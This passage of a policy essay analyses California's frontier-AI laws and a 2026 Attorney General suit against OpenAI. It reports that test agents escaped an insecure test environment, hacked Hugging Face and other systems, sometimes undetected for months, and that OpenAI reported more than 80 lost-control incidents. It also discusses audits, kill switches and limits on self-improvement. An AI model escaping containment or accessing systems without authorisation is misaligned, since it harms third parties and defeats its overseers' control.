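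SB 1047 would have required the report within 72 hours, so the state might have heard about earlier incidents before the July attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes Bonta's allegation that OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. A prompt report about that might have led somebody to examine the test environment in time. But a company can report only what it notices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs. If it missed them, even the strictest reporting rule would not have led to a report until Hugging Face contacted the company.

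### The Attorney General's suit

Bonta filed his suit against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He alleges that they knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, while assuring the public that the testing was strictly controlled. In its press release, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office blames an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

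Bonta's first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He bases it on OpenAI's statements about safety and its agents' unauthorised access to other people's systems. His second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct, such as polluting a river, that interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. He argues that unsafe testing exposes businesses, public institutions and internet users to harm that outweighs the testing's social value.

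The suit covers much more than Hugging Face. Xinhua reports that, according to the state, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, and had made only 27 of them public. IBTimes UK rightly cautions that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. Still, the state learned of most of them by asking, using investigative powers that do not depend on SB 53. The law's reporting rules did not require OpenAI to disclose an incident unless someone was injured or the incident involved both deception and a greater risk of catastrophe.

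*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Bonta's complaint that OpenAI had answered his questions with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. In September, he had joined a coalition of 25 attorneys general who asked Congress for mandatory federal oversight of safety testing and for investigators with direct access to companies' books and records, neither of which SB 53 provides.

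The state wants court orders that would stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the orders would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. Bonta also asks for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the return of improperly obtained money or property, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

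OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had worked extensively and transparently to understand and address the problem, and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He told the Associated Press that this work included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

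Bonta's own September statement gives some support to Pusateri's point about other laboratories, since it referred to critical incidents "at multiple frontier AI labs". The point is more relevant to whether OpenAI was careless. It does not answer the claim that OpenAI misled the public, because a company can have the same problem as its competitors and still describe it falsely.

### Why not SB 53?

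In September, California Attorney General Bonta's office said the state was working to hold AI companies accountable "under SB 53" and existing consumer protection laws. Two months later, the caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision. Bonta's press release does not mention SB 53 either.

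But two of his allegations resemble violations of SB 53. He claims that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that it made misleading statements about safety.

The older Unfair Competition Law probably suits his case better than SB 53. SB 53 requires a company to follow its published protocol, but not internal policies left out of it. Its rule on false statements concerns catastrophic risk and compliance with the protocol, so it may not cover a misleading assurance about ordinary network security. The good-faith exception added in September 2025 might also give OpenAI a defence. The Unfair Competition Law covers business practices of every kind and does not require the state to prove intent to deceive.

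The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" practices, so the state can use it to pursue violations of other statutes, which could in principle include SB 53. Bonta could then ask a judge to order the violation stopped, although SB 53 itself does not expressly let him seek such an order. If courts accept this, Wiener conceded less than it seemed when he left injunctions out of the bill.

The penalties are hard to compare because the total under the older law depends on how a court counts violations. At $2,500 per violation, the two defendants would need 200 violations each to reach a combined $1 million. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a business misled, and OpenAI has a great many users. If Bonta can prove that a few sentences were misleading, the penalty could be larger under the older law than under the one written for AI developers.

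### What SB 1047 would have added

The table compares the routes that California has, or would have had, for dealing with the break-in.

| | SB 53 as signed | The suit of November 2026 | SB 1047 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Broken protocol, false statement, missing document or report | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice; public nuisance | Broken safety duty |
| Harm needed for a fine | No | No | Yes, or imminent risk |
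| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | 10 percent of computing cost, or 30 percent for a later violation |
| Court orders | No express power | Requested under both claims | Available for any violation |

SB 1047 would have partly covered a model in testing. According to LegiPlex, its duties applied before a developer began to train a covered model. By then, OpenAI would have needed the ability to shut the model down, reasonable protection against misuse, and a safety protocol with procedures that met its duty to take reasonable care against producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. These duties would have continued during testing.

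The bill's best-known rule, the ban on using or releasing a dangerous model, would have helped less because it did not apply to training or "reasonable evaluation". That exemption addressed one of Anthropic's complaints, which was fair, since nobody can find out whether a model is dangerous without running it. The case would then have depended on whether OpenAI's evaluation was "reasonable". Bonta's description of models that OpenAI "knew to be dangerous" in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" is close to what a prosecutor would have had to prove. OpenAI could have answered that measuring a model's full hacking ability requires turning its safeguards off, and that it had tried to isolate the test.

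OpenAI could also have made Pusateri's argument more effectively than it can now, because SB 1047 would have required courts to compare a developer's protocol with those of its peers. If every major laboratory had lost control of agents in tests, OpenAI's precautions might have looked normal.

If Bonta had proved a violation, the condition that had removed most fines from SB 1047 would not have protected OpenAI, because harm to property of any size was enough for a fine. That fine could have been many times what SB 53 allows when a company breaks its protocol, and SB 53 allows no fine for carelessness that the protocol permits. In this case the state lost more from the removal of the duty of care than it would have from the removal of fines for harmless violations.

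The difference is smaller for court orders. Under SB 1047, Bonta could have sought an injunction over any violation, but he would have had to show that it threatened irreparable injury. He is seeking much the same order now. Without a statute that lists a developer's safety duties, he has to persuade a judge that testing software can be a public nuisance and that its dangers outweigh its value. He may well succeed, but a judge would have had more guidance if the Legislature had decided what a careful developer owes the public.

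Audits are the provision most likely to have changed what happened before July, but SB 1047 required only that the first audit take place during 2026, without fixing a month. In the spring, an auditor with access to unredacted records could have asked who had checked the isolation of the test environment and who was watching the agents. By the autumn, it would have been too late to change those events. The audits in the July 2025 text of SB 53 would have come years too late.

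Even a well-timed auditor might have missed the escape. The auditor would have checked whether the company complied with its duties and its protocol, and even the OpenAI staff who ran the tests did not notice the escape. An auditor would have had a better chance of noticing a pattern of lost control across dozens of incidents, especially if OpenAI had kept records of them. SB 1047 would also have required companies to publish redacted audit reports, so the gap between 80 incidents and 27 disclosures might have become public without a subpoena.

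Wiener responded to the break-in by asking for outside checks, this time voluntary ones. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that on 4 September he and two legislators from New York and Illinois urged the leading companies to negotiate a common framework for the pace of development, with third parties to verify it. They said the pact was not a replacement for government action, but that they expected the technology to move faster than governments could.

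## Attempts to restore what was given up (2026)

By the start of December 2026, California had not enacted any of the dropped duties. Newsom had signed two laws about auditors. He had also ordered a study of tougher rules and released its recommendations, and legislators had begun drafting bills based on them. Most of the recommendations revive ideas from SB 1047 or the July 2025 text of SB 53, and a few go further than either.

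### Auditors, but no duty to hire one

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had added yearly audits to SB 53 in July 2025. SB 813 lets the state certify independent verification organizations to assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

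Neither law requires a developer to hire an outside reviewer. A large frontier developer will be able to choose a certified organization to assess its safety protocol, but it can also decline outside review. SB 53 still requires it to describe how it uses third parties, and it can comply by stating that it uses none.

EIN Presswire's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, a press release by the two legislators, describes a different, earlier proposal by McNerney for a commission of industry experts, academics and officials that would write voluntary safety standards, modeled on the LEED ratings for green buildings. Such standards would have given auditors something to measure against, but would have put no more pressure on a reluctant company than the signed laws do.

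The July 2025 text of SB 53 relied on mandatory audits to create a market for auditors, who were in short supply. The 2026 laws instead set rules for auditors first, without requiring companies to hire them. This order has an advantage, because a company that must hire an auditor in an unregulated market can pick the most lenient one. But until a law requires audits, the companies most likely to pay for them are those with the fewest problems to hide.

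The state will also have to decide what counts as independence when only the developer can supply much of what an auditor needs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for. METR could hardly have been as thorough without the credits, and its use of them does not show that it softened its findings. But Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

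### The September order

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26*. It gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for independent verification organizations. By 1 December 2027, the agency must also finish preparing for a second set of duties, apparently AB 1405's registry, and start carrying them out. According to Stan, SB 813 gave the state until 2028 to certify verifiers. The order speeds up that process, but developers still can't hire a certified verifier until well into 2027.

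The order also told the agency to report by 16 November on whether four changes to the law were technically feasible and likely to work:

- independent verification organizations would work inside large frontier developers' laboratories and carry out periodic audits;
- outsiders would verify the protocols, transparency reports and risk assessments that the law already requires;
- frontier models would have a "kill switch", which an outside verifier would test on an ongoing basis;
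- the definition of a critical safety incident would take in a range of cases in which a developer loses control of a model.

Newsom requested only advice in the order, which did not require any company to install a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. He was using the phrase for something he wanted to study, though opponents of SB 1047 had used it in 2024 to attack the bill's shutdown requirement.

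CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls this a "change of tune" by Newsom, who had vetoed a bill containing some of the same measures. But his veto message had not criticised the audits or the shutdown duty, so he could ask for both in 2026 without contradicting it. He had also argued in 2024 that regulators should look at how people use a model, not only at its size. The four changes do not address that complaint, since they apply to large frontier developers or frontier models, which SB 53 defines mostly by size.

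The first change would go further than SB 1047, whose auditors would have visited once a year. An evaluator who works in the building can watch tests as they run and ask a researcher why an alert went unanswered. But someone who spends every day with a company's staff may come to see things as they do.

### What the November report proposes

The agency published its 85-page report on 18 November, after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts. The experts included Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office for part of the Biden administration, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and regulation. The report's recommendations are close to an outline for legislation, whereas the 2025 Working Group had stated principles and taken no position on any bill.

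The table compares the report's proposals with the earlier texts and with the law as it stood at the start of December. It relies on descriptions of the proposals by the governor's office, CalMatters and expert readers.

| Subject | Earlier texts | Law in December 2026 | November proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Yearly from 2026 (SB 1047) or 2030 (July 2025) | Rules for auditors; no duty to hire one | Mandatory, through training, development and deployment |
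| Safety standards | Regulator's guidance binding (February 2024) | Each developer sets its own | State sets a binding minimum |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls (SB 1047) | No requirement | Developer must demonstrate it can; state can order it |
| Incident reports | 72 hours (SB 1047) | 15 days; four narrow categories | 48 hours; wider categories |
| Whistleblowers | Contractors protected (July 2025) | Safety staff only, for reports of danger | Adds contractors and former employees |
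| Size of company | No revenue test (SB 1047); $100 million (July 2025) | Full duties above $500 million | Heavy research spending is enough |
| AI that designs AI | No specific rule | Protocol covers risks from internal use | State can set limits; developers disclose computing used |
| Liability for harm | Duty of reasonable care, with penalties (SB 1047) | Ordinary negligence law | None in the published summaries |

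The proposal on standards would change SB 53 most, because the state would set standards that every AI company must follow, regardless of the company's own protocol. SB 1047 came close to this only in its February 2024 text, which required developers to implement guidance from the Frontier Model Division.

Anthropic's July 2024 objection that a state could easily require the wrong practices still applies here. The report partly addresses it, because according to CalMatters the state's standards would refer to national and international ones. Anthropic's case is also weaker now, because the developers have had two more years to work out good practice and still lost control of agents in tests.

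The report recommends that California license independent verification organizations and revoke the license of any that loses its independence or technical skill. It also suggests that legislators consider letting state officials assign auditors to companies. Under the audit requirement proposed in July 2025, each developer would have hired its own auditor, giving auditors a reason to be lenient because developers could replace them the next year.

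The report does not settle who pays for a mandatory audit or who chooses the auditor, and much of the audit's value depends on those answers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote that the report explicitly leaves both questions to the Legislature. His comment appears in a selection of praise that the governor's office published on 19 November, so it comes from a friendly reader.

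Only one of the shutdown proposal's two parts restores something from SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled, and under the report's proposal they would have to demonstrate that they can. The other part would let state officials order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, which no version of SB 1047 allowed. Under the bill, the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge, and under the early texts would first have had to show harm or an imminent threat.

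The argument for leaving out the judge is that AI agents can do a great deal of damage in the days it takes to arrange a hearing. But an official who can switch off a company's main product has enormous leverage over it, and a mistaken order could cost more than any fine in either bill. An order would also do little about a model that people have already downloaded. Bullock had expected the idea to be "kind of silly" but found the report's treatment of it useful.

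The proposed 48-hour deadline for incident reports would replace SB 53's usual 15 days and is shorter than SB 1047's 72 hours. SB 53 already allows only 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The wider definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline, because the deadline applies only to incidents the law covers. Newsom's order called for a definition that would cover the incidents developers had recently reported, so whoever drafts it will have the Hugging Face break-in in mind.

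The new definition will be hard to write. If it covers every time an agent leaves its test environment, Cal OES may receive many reports of trivial escapes, but requiring serious damage would repeat the present definition's fault. The July 2025 text, which covered a loss of control that caused any damage to property, would be a reasonable place to start. Bullock liked the proposal on a first reading but warned that a lot depends on the details of the legal text.

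Two other proposals reverse the cuts of September 2025 fairly directly. The first would protect contractors who report dangers, as the July text did, and would also protect former employees. The second would change who must comply. According to AVERI, a non-profit that promotes auditing of frontier AI, the report recommends counting a company as a large frontier developer if it spends heavily on research, whatever its revenue. This would cover a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells almost nothing, which both the July and September texts left out.

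Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 contained a precursor to the report's proposed limits on "recursive self-improvement", which the governor's office defines as a model's ability to design its own successor without human input. Some experts fear that each generation would then be harder for people to understand or control than the last. The proposals would let the state limit the practice, and would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

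Bullock read this proposal as a ban, but the governor's summary describes a "power to cap". If the summary is right, the proposal would forbid nothing until an official used that power. A cap would also need a measurable boundary, but engineers already use AI to write much of their code, and "without human input" is hard to define when people work alongside the AI. The disclosure rule, by contrast, concerns a quantity that a company can count.

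The report also proposes public money for CalCompute, the computing cluster that SB 53 planned but did not fund. The money would come from a state surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors. The cluster's funding would then depend on the amount of auditing, giving its supporters one more reason to want compulsory audits.

### Liability stays out

Nobody in Sacramento has clearly tried to reverse Wiener's biggest concession. Neither the governor's summary nor CalMatters' list includes a duty of reasonable care or penalties tied to harm, and neither gives new amounts for SB 53's fines. Both also omit SB 1047's customer checks for computing clusters and any express ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, although binding standards and shutdown orders could have an effect similar to a ban.

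If legislators adopted the whole list, California would act earlier than it would have under SB 1047, but injured people would still have to rely on ordinary negligence law. A published state standard might help them, because their lawyers could cite it as evidence of what a careful company does.

The loudest calls for liability have come from members of Congress. In September Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, said in a video that anyone creating AI that does illegal things "should either face liability or criminal sanction" (Los Angeles Times, *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*, 2026). He later announced a federal bill that would create a new agency, place independent auditors in every frontier laboratory, and impose criminal penalties on developers who disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an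 unauthorised system. It would also ban recursive self-improvement, at least temporarily (Common Dreams, *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*). The bill has little chance in the current Congress, because the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, has said he hopes any safeguards will be voluntary.

### The bills and the order planned for December

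On 1 December Newsom said that four legislators, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the report, and that he would issue another executive order the following week to promote them. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) identifies two legislators with relevant proposals. Senator Josh Becker has put forward a bill on the pace of AI development, and McNerney has proposed state safety standards and mandatory safety evaluations. McNerney's proposal would add the duty that his own SB 813 lacks.

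The planned order would let agencies begin administrative work on bills the Legislature has not yet passed. An agency can prepare forms, hire staff and draft regulations, but it cannot require anything of developers until a bill becomes law. If legislators change the bills much, some of that work will be wasted.

Newsom wanted a special session, in which new laws can take effect sooner, but he had little time left. A new Legislature takes its seats on 7 December and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January, so Wolffe thinks Becerra is more likely than Newsom to call one. Becerra has called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". These promises are close to the report's main headings, and he did not mention liability either.

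Becerra's promise matters more than Newsom's order because Becerra will sign or veto whatever passes. But he has not yet had to negotiate with the companies. In 2024 Newsom also said he wanted enforceable consequences, and a year later he signed a law with a maximum fine of $1 million.

### OpenAI changes its position

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but registered no position on SB 53 in 2025. Some later accounts conflate its positions on the two bills. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) refers to "concerns from OpenAI and other similar companies against SB 53" as if the company had opposed that bill too. OpenAI preferred federal rules, but it never publicly asked Newsom to veto SB 53.

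In August 2026, after the break-in, OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53. It explained its reasoning in a later policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which says that the break-in and other incidents show the need for stronger safety and cybersecurity standards across the industry. The paper also says that governments should require developers to secure the systems they control, and it supports evaluations before deployment and independent assessments. In 2024 OpenAI had argued that states should leave such matters to the federal government.

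OpenAI had a clear interest in the change. After its agents had attacked another business, it could expect new rules whatever it said, and rules for the whole industry would also bind its competitors. The proposals may still be sincere, but given that interest, legislators should look at which rules the company wants.

OpenAI had already set out a federal plan, apparently in June, before the break-in. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes summaries of it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing office, would have to evaluate the most capable models and recommend precautions, but "not to approve or block deployments". The plan would also override state laws that regulate the same risks. If Congress adopted it, California would probably lose the power to order a shutdown, and possibly SB 53 itself. OpenAI could consistently want a stronger SB 53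 until Congress acts and want it overridden afterwards, so a legislator would be wrong to read its support as backing for a lasting state regime.

Anthropic's published response to the November report was warm and general. Its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged by progress on issues like the independent evaluation of AI models. Audits had been the first concern in Amodei's August 2024 letter to Newsom, and Anthropic did not ask for them to be restored when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025. In the remarks CalMatters reports, Anthropic does not say whether it accepts state-set standards or shutdown orders, which would conflict much more sharply with its 2024 position.

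Cuéllar was one of the three leaders of the Working Group whose report shaped SB 53, and he now speaks for a company the law regulates. He and twelve others also wrote a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), which argues that California's choices will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

### A base in some states, a limit in others

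SB 53 has helped legislators pursue stronger laws by giving them definitions, duties and documents to build on. It has also held such laws back, because companies and governors have treated it as the most that any state should require.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to align the bill with SB 53, and she signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it on California's model. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained an office to oversee developers, so SB 53 did not set the limit on every point. But it gave a governor who wanted a milder bill an existing law to point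 to, from the state where most of the companies are based.

Illinois's law, SB 315, resembles SB 53 but restores the requirement for independent audits, which Wiener had dropped to satisfy opponents. OpenAI's plan proposes a federal framework similar to SB 315, so a leading developer has accepted the Illinois law as a model, at least for a federal law that would replace state laws.

California Political Review's *Newsom floats prospect of special session or executive action on AI* (2026), a reprint of a Politico article, credits SB 53 with starting "a cross-country tour of copycat lawmaking". That seems fair for Illinois, but New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, before Wiener added safety protocols and incident reports to SB 53. SB 53 changed the content of New York's law but did not inspire it.

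### Washington's attempts to override the states

The greatest threat to building on SB 53 comes from the federal government. On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order meant to discourage states from regulating AI. An executive order cannot override a state statute without an act of Congress or a court ruling. According to Broadband Breakfast, Wiener told a Washington conference in February 2026 that SB 53 would make a good national standard, and called it "absurd" to pass no federal rules and tell the states not to pass any either.

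Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former member of Trump's White House staff, describes a group in and around the administration who considered state transparency laws a bigger threat than the catastrophes those laws address. The essay calls this a mistake. It says the administration then went much further than SB 53 by cutting off public access to an Anthropic model and apparently asking OpenAI to limit one of its models to a small number of American companies. California had given up its ban on dangerous releases partly because industry found it too burdensome. By this account, the federal government was restricting releases within a year of SB 53's signing, without telling companies what standard they had to meet.

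A 269-page draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would override state AI laws, though people were still arguing about how far when Mowshowitz wrote. He had not yet read the bill and declined to judge it. The effect of such a law on California depends on its wording. The November proposals would survive if the federal standard were a minimum, but not if it were a maximum.

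Wiener, who won Pelosi's old seat in November, will have a vote on this. Entrevue's *A New Face in US Congress to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* reports that he wants a federal regulator, audits, whistleblower protections and an emergency stop, and opposes any broad override of state laws. These proposals largely match SB 1047. The article also reports that Public First Action, which receives substantial funding from Anthropic, spent more than $3 million supporting his campaign. Wiener rejects the suggestion that this ties him to the industry.

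### The law's influence and the effect of the incidents

The timing helps separate the effects of SB 53 from those of the events of summer 2026. New York had adopted parts of SB 53, Illinois was working on its version, and OpenAI had written its federal plan before anyone knew of the Hugging Face break-in. McNerney and Bauer-Kahan had introduced their two bills in 2025. Fear of the July attack cannot explain any of these steps, though it may have helped the auditor bills pass.

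Pressure for a stronger regulator also predated the attack. In February 2026, *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), the California Attorney General's official summary of a proposed ballot measure, described a seven-member AI Safety Commission. Companies would have had to submit safety plans to it and notify it before expanding their systems' capabilities. The proposed commission was bolder than the Frontier Model Division, and the measure's backers were trying to bypass the Legislature.

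In the same month, Wiener predicted that audits might return under California's next governor, which suggests he saw no prospect of getting them from Newsom. Seven months later, Newsom was asking for auditors inside the laboratories. Explaining the change, he told Politico, "After that Hugging Face incident weeks ago, we were on this." His order cites agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and attempts to use AI to create biological weapons. He also blamed the Trump administration for doing "absolutely nothing", a contrast that is useful to him because he will probably run for president.

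The governor's review also came before the Department of Technology had published its first annual report, which is SB 53's own procedure for keeping its definitions current. So the law's own procedures did not prompt the push to strengthen it, and its reporting rules may not even have alerted the state to the break-in.

SB 53 did shape the 2026 push. Two of the four changes in Newsom's order amend or verify something the law created, and a verifier needs a published protocol to check. Without a frontier law in place by that summer, legislators would first have had to agree on who counts as a developer and what a safety protocol is, which took Wiener most of two years.

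## The arguments over whether the concessions were worth making

Wiener gave up liability, audits and a ban on dangerous releases, and he got a signed law. Whether that was a good bargain depends on what he could have gotten by refusing, and people who worked on the bills or followed them closely disagree about that. Defenders of the bargain mostly compare SB 53 with no law at all, while critics on the safety side compare it with SB 1047 or the stronger July 2025 text.

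### The case for the bargain

Wiener defends the concessions on the grounds that Newsom would not have signed a stronger bill. In a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode published three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, he says that SB 1047 was a liability law, that this "didn't fly", and that SB 53 is therefore a transparency law (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). His argument has two premises, that Newsom would have vetoed liability again and that a signed disclosure law does more good than a vetoed liability law.

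The first premise can be challenged, because Newsom did not object to liability in his veto message and Wiener never sent him a second bill that contained it. But other strict technology bills failed in 2025 while weaker ones passed. Jefferson Public Radio's *California regulated Big Tech, but just barely* (2025), a year-end review, reports that bills to make data centres disclose their water and power use failed, while a bill that let regulators look into the subject passed. A ban on harmful chatbot conversations with children failed, and a bill that only required protocols for suicidal users became law. A new liability bill would probably have met the same resistance. The pattern is weaker evidence that audits or protection for contractors would have failed, because those provisions burdened companies much less than liability did.

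The second argument is that legally requiring developers to keep their own promises is better than relying on voluntary pledges. Adam Billen of Encode told the September 2025 hearing that SB 53 would be the first law to "actually hold them accountable to those promises", according to a transcript published by CalMatters. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, complained in a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops.

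The best reply is that each company writes the promises it has to keep. Wiener told the podcast's hosts that a company without a safety policy could say so, but that the public reaction would deter most companies from doing that. His law is stricter than he suggested for the largest developers, which must have a protocol, but a very thin one would be enough, so the law still relies heavily on companies' fear of embarrassment. Wiener predicted "pretty good compliance", with disputes mainly over what companies black out as trade secrets.

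Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, offers a different defence, calling transparency rules "evidence-generating policy" in San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. He reasons that nobody yet knows which harms AI will cause, so a first law should collect the information legislators will need to write a better one.

This is a good reason to start with disclosure instead of liability, but a poor defence of the September amendments, which reduced what the state and the public would learn. If the law's purpose is to produce evidence, those cuts weakened it more than the lower fines did. Woodside himself explained to the newspaper that the theft of a model matters even before anyone is hurt, because whoever fully controls the stolen copy can train its safeguards away.

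Finally, supporters argue that legislators can improve a first law later. Anthropic wrote in its endorsement that the choice was between developing rules "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow". Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point about SB 1047 in 2024, warning opponents that if a disaster came first, they would like the resulting law far less. Wiener made the same argument at the September hearing when asked about innovation.

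This argument depends on someone coming back to improve the law. Wiener told the podcast in October 2025 that he had no specific plans for AI legislation in 2026, and the San Francisco Public Press reports that in November he had no plans to update SB 53. The serious attempt to strengthen it came after the break-in at Hugging Face, so California still legislated in reaction to an incident, though it already had a law to amend.

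### Objections from safety advocates

Critics' most concrete objection is that the cuts removed the means of checking whether companies keep their promises. Tracy Rosenberg, advocacy director of Oakland Privacy, had supported an early draft of SB 53 partly for its broad whistleblower rules. She told the San Francisco Public Press that legislators had "winnowed" the rules down to cover only certain people in certain parts of a company. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, called the narrowing "concerning" for such a lightly regulated industry. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks to civilization, objected similarly to the incident-reporting rules, calling the theft of a model's weights a "huge, huge red flag" that the authorities should hear about before it causes injuries.

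Sunny Gandhi of Encode defended the narrower whistleblower rules, arguing that the more people the law protects, the more of them might use it unfairly against a company, and that the labs had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. That risk is real, but other industries have trade secrets too. The newspaper compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways, and found that the federal laws all protect contractors as well as employees. Gandhi's argument would justify limiting what a contractor may reveal and to whom, but not the act's lack of protection for a contractor who reports a danger confidentially to the Attorney General.

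SB 53 lets safety staff report a serious danger before anyone is hurt, so the newspaper's own criticism goes too far in listing the law as giving no protection before harm occurs, apart from predictions of catastrophe. Rosenberg's point that such an employee needs something of a "crystal ball" is more convincing, because the danger must be linked to a catastrophe of the size the law defines.

A second objection is that companies gained credit for rules they already followed. Transformer wrote that SB 53 would require a handful of powerful companies to publish documents that most of them already shared, "albeit inconsistently". Anthropic had acknowledged this in its endorsement.

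Lawfare replies that the law also binds companies with worse habits, such as xAI, which had drawn criticism for opaque safety testing after its chatbot Grok produced antisemitic content. This is a good answer as far as publication goes, because a rule can change a good deal for the least careful company even if it changes nothing for the most careful. But Lawfare thereby concedes that SB 53 mostly preserved existing practice at the leading laboratories, so anyone who thought that practice inadequate in 2025 had little reason to be satisfied with the law.

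The third objection is that a weak law may use up the public's demand for a strong one, because legislators can say they have dealt with the subject. Rosenberg came closest to this when she said that if SB 53 was the only AI safety law California would ever sign, it was "nowhere near good enough". The San Francisco Public Press adds the related fear that other states would copy a template that favours the industry, and New York did adopt much of SB 53's text.

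By May 2026, Wiener was no longer satisfied with transparency either. His campaign's *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026) says "transparency is not enough" and calls for minimum safety standards, independent verification and steep fines. It would let courts stop development by laboratories that repeatedly and wilfully break the standards. It would also let federal regulators read whatever companies redacted, which SB 53 does not let California do. Wiener published the platform before the Hugging Face break-in, so even without that incident he wanted stricter rules than SB 53 had given him. But he was asking for them from Congress, where he hoped to sit, and it is easier to propose rules in a campaign platform than to write them into a bill.

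### The industry's objections

The trade groups that opposed SB 53 did not think Wiener had conceded too much. According to Transformer, companies complained in his office about needless paperwork, the exposure of trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. San Francisco Public Press reports that the Chamber of Commerce argued for no disclosure over requiring companies to explain their redactions.

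The complaint about paperwork is weak because the law's full duties, by that newspaper's count, fell on five companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Their combined market value was nearly $5.7 trillion. Nathan Calvin, by then at Encode, thought some opponents were "just never going to be happy". The concern about secrets is stronger, but the final law lets companies redact them.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, made a more careful argument for federal rules in his conversation with Wiener. He agreed that nothing in the law stops California from acting, and he would let states regulate how landlords or employers use AI, or what data centres do to the local electricity supply. But he thinks Congress should decide how companies build frontier models, because that affects people in Minnesota as much as people in California. His co-host Kevin Frazier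 added that Wiener objects when other states try to apply their abortion laws beyond their borders.

Wiener answered that a rule for companies doing business in California is very different from putting someone in another state in prison. He accepted that a good federal law would be better than fifty different sets of state rules. But he had written California's net neutrality law in 2018, and seven years later Congress still had not passed a net neutrality law or a general data privacy law.

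Rozenshtein is probably right that Congress, rather than the states, should regulate frontier models if it is willing to. But that argument does not help much with the choice Wiener faced in 2025, when the alternative to a California law was no law. It does give Congress a reason to replace SB 53 with a federal law at least as strong.

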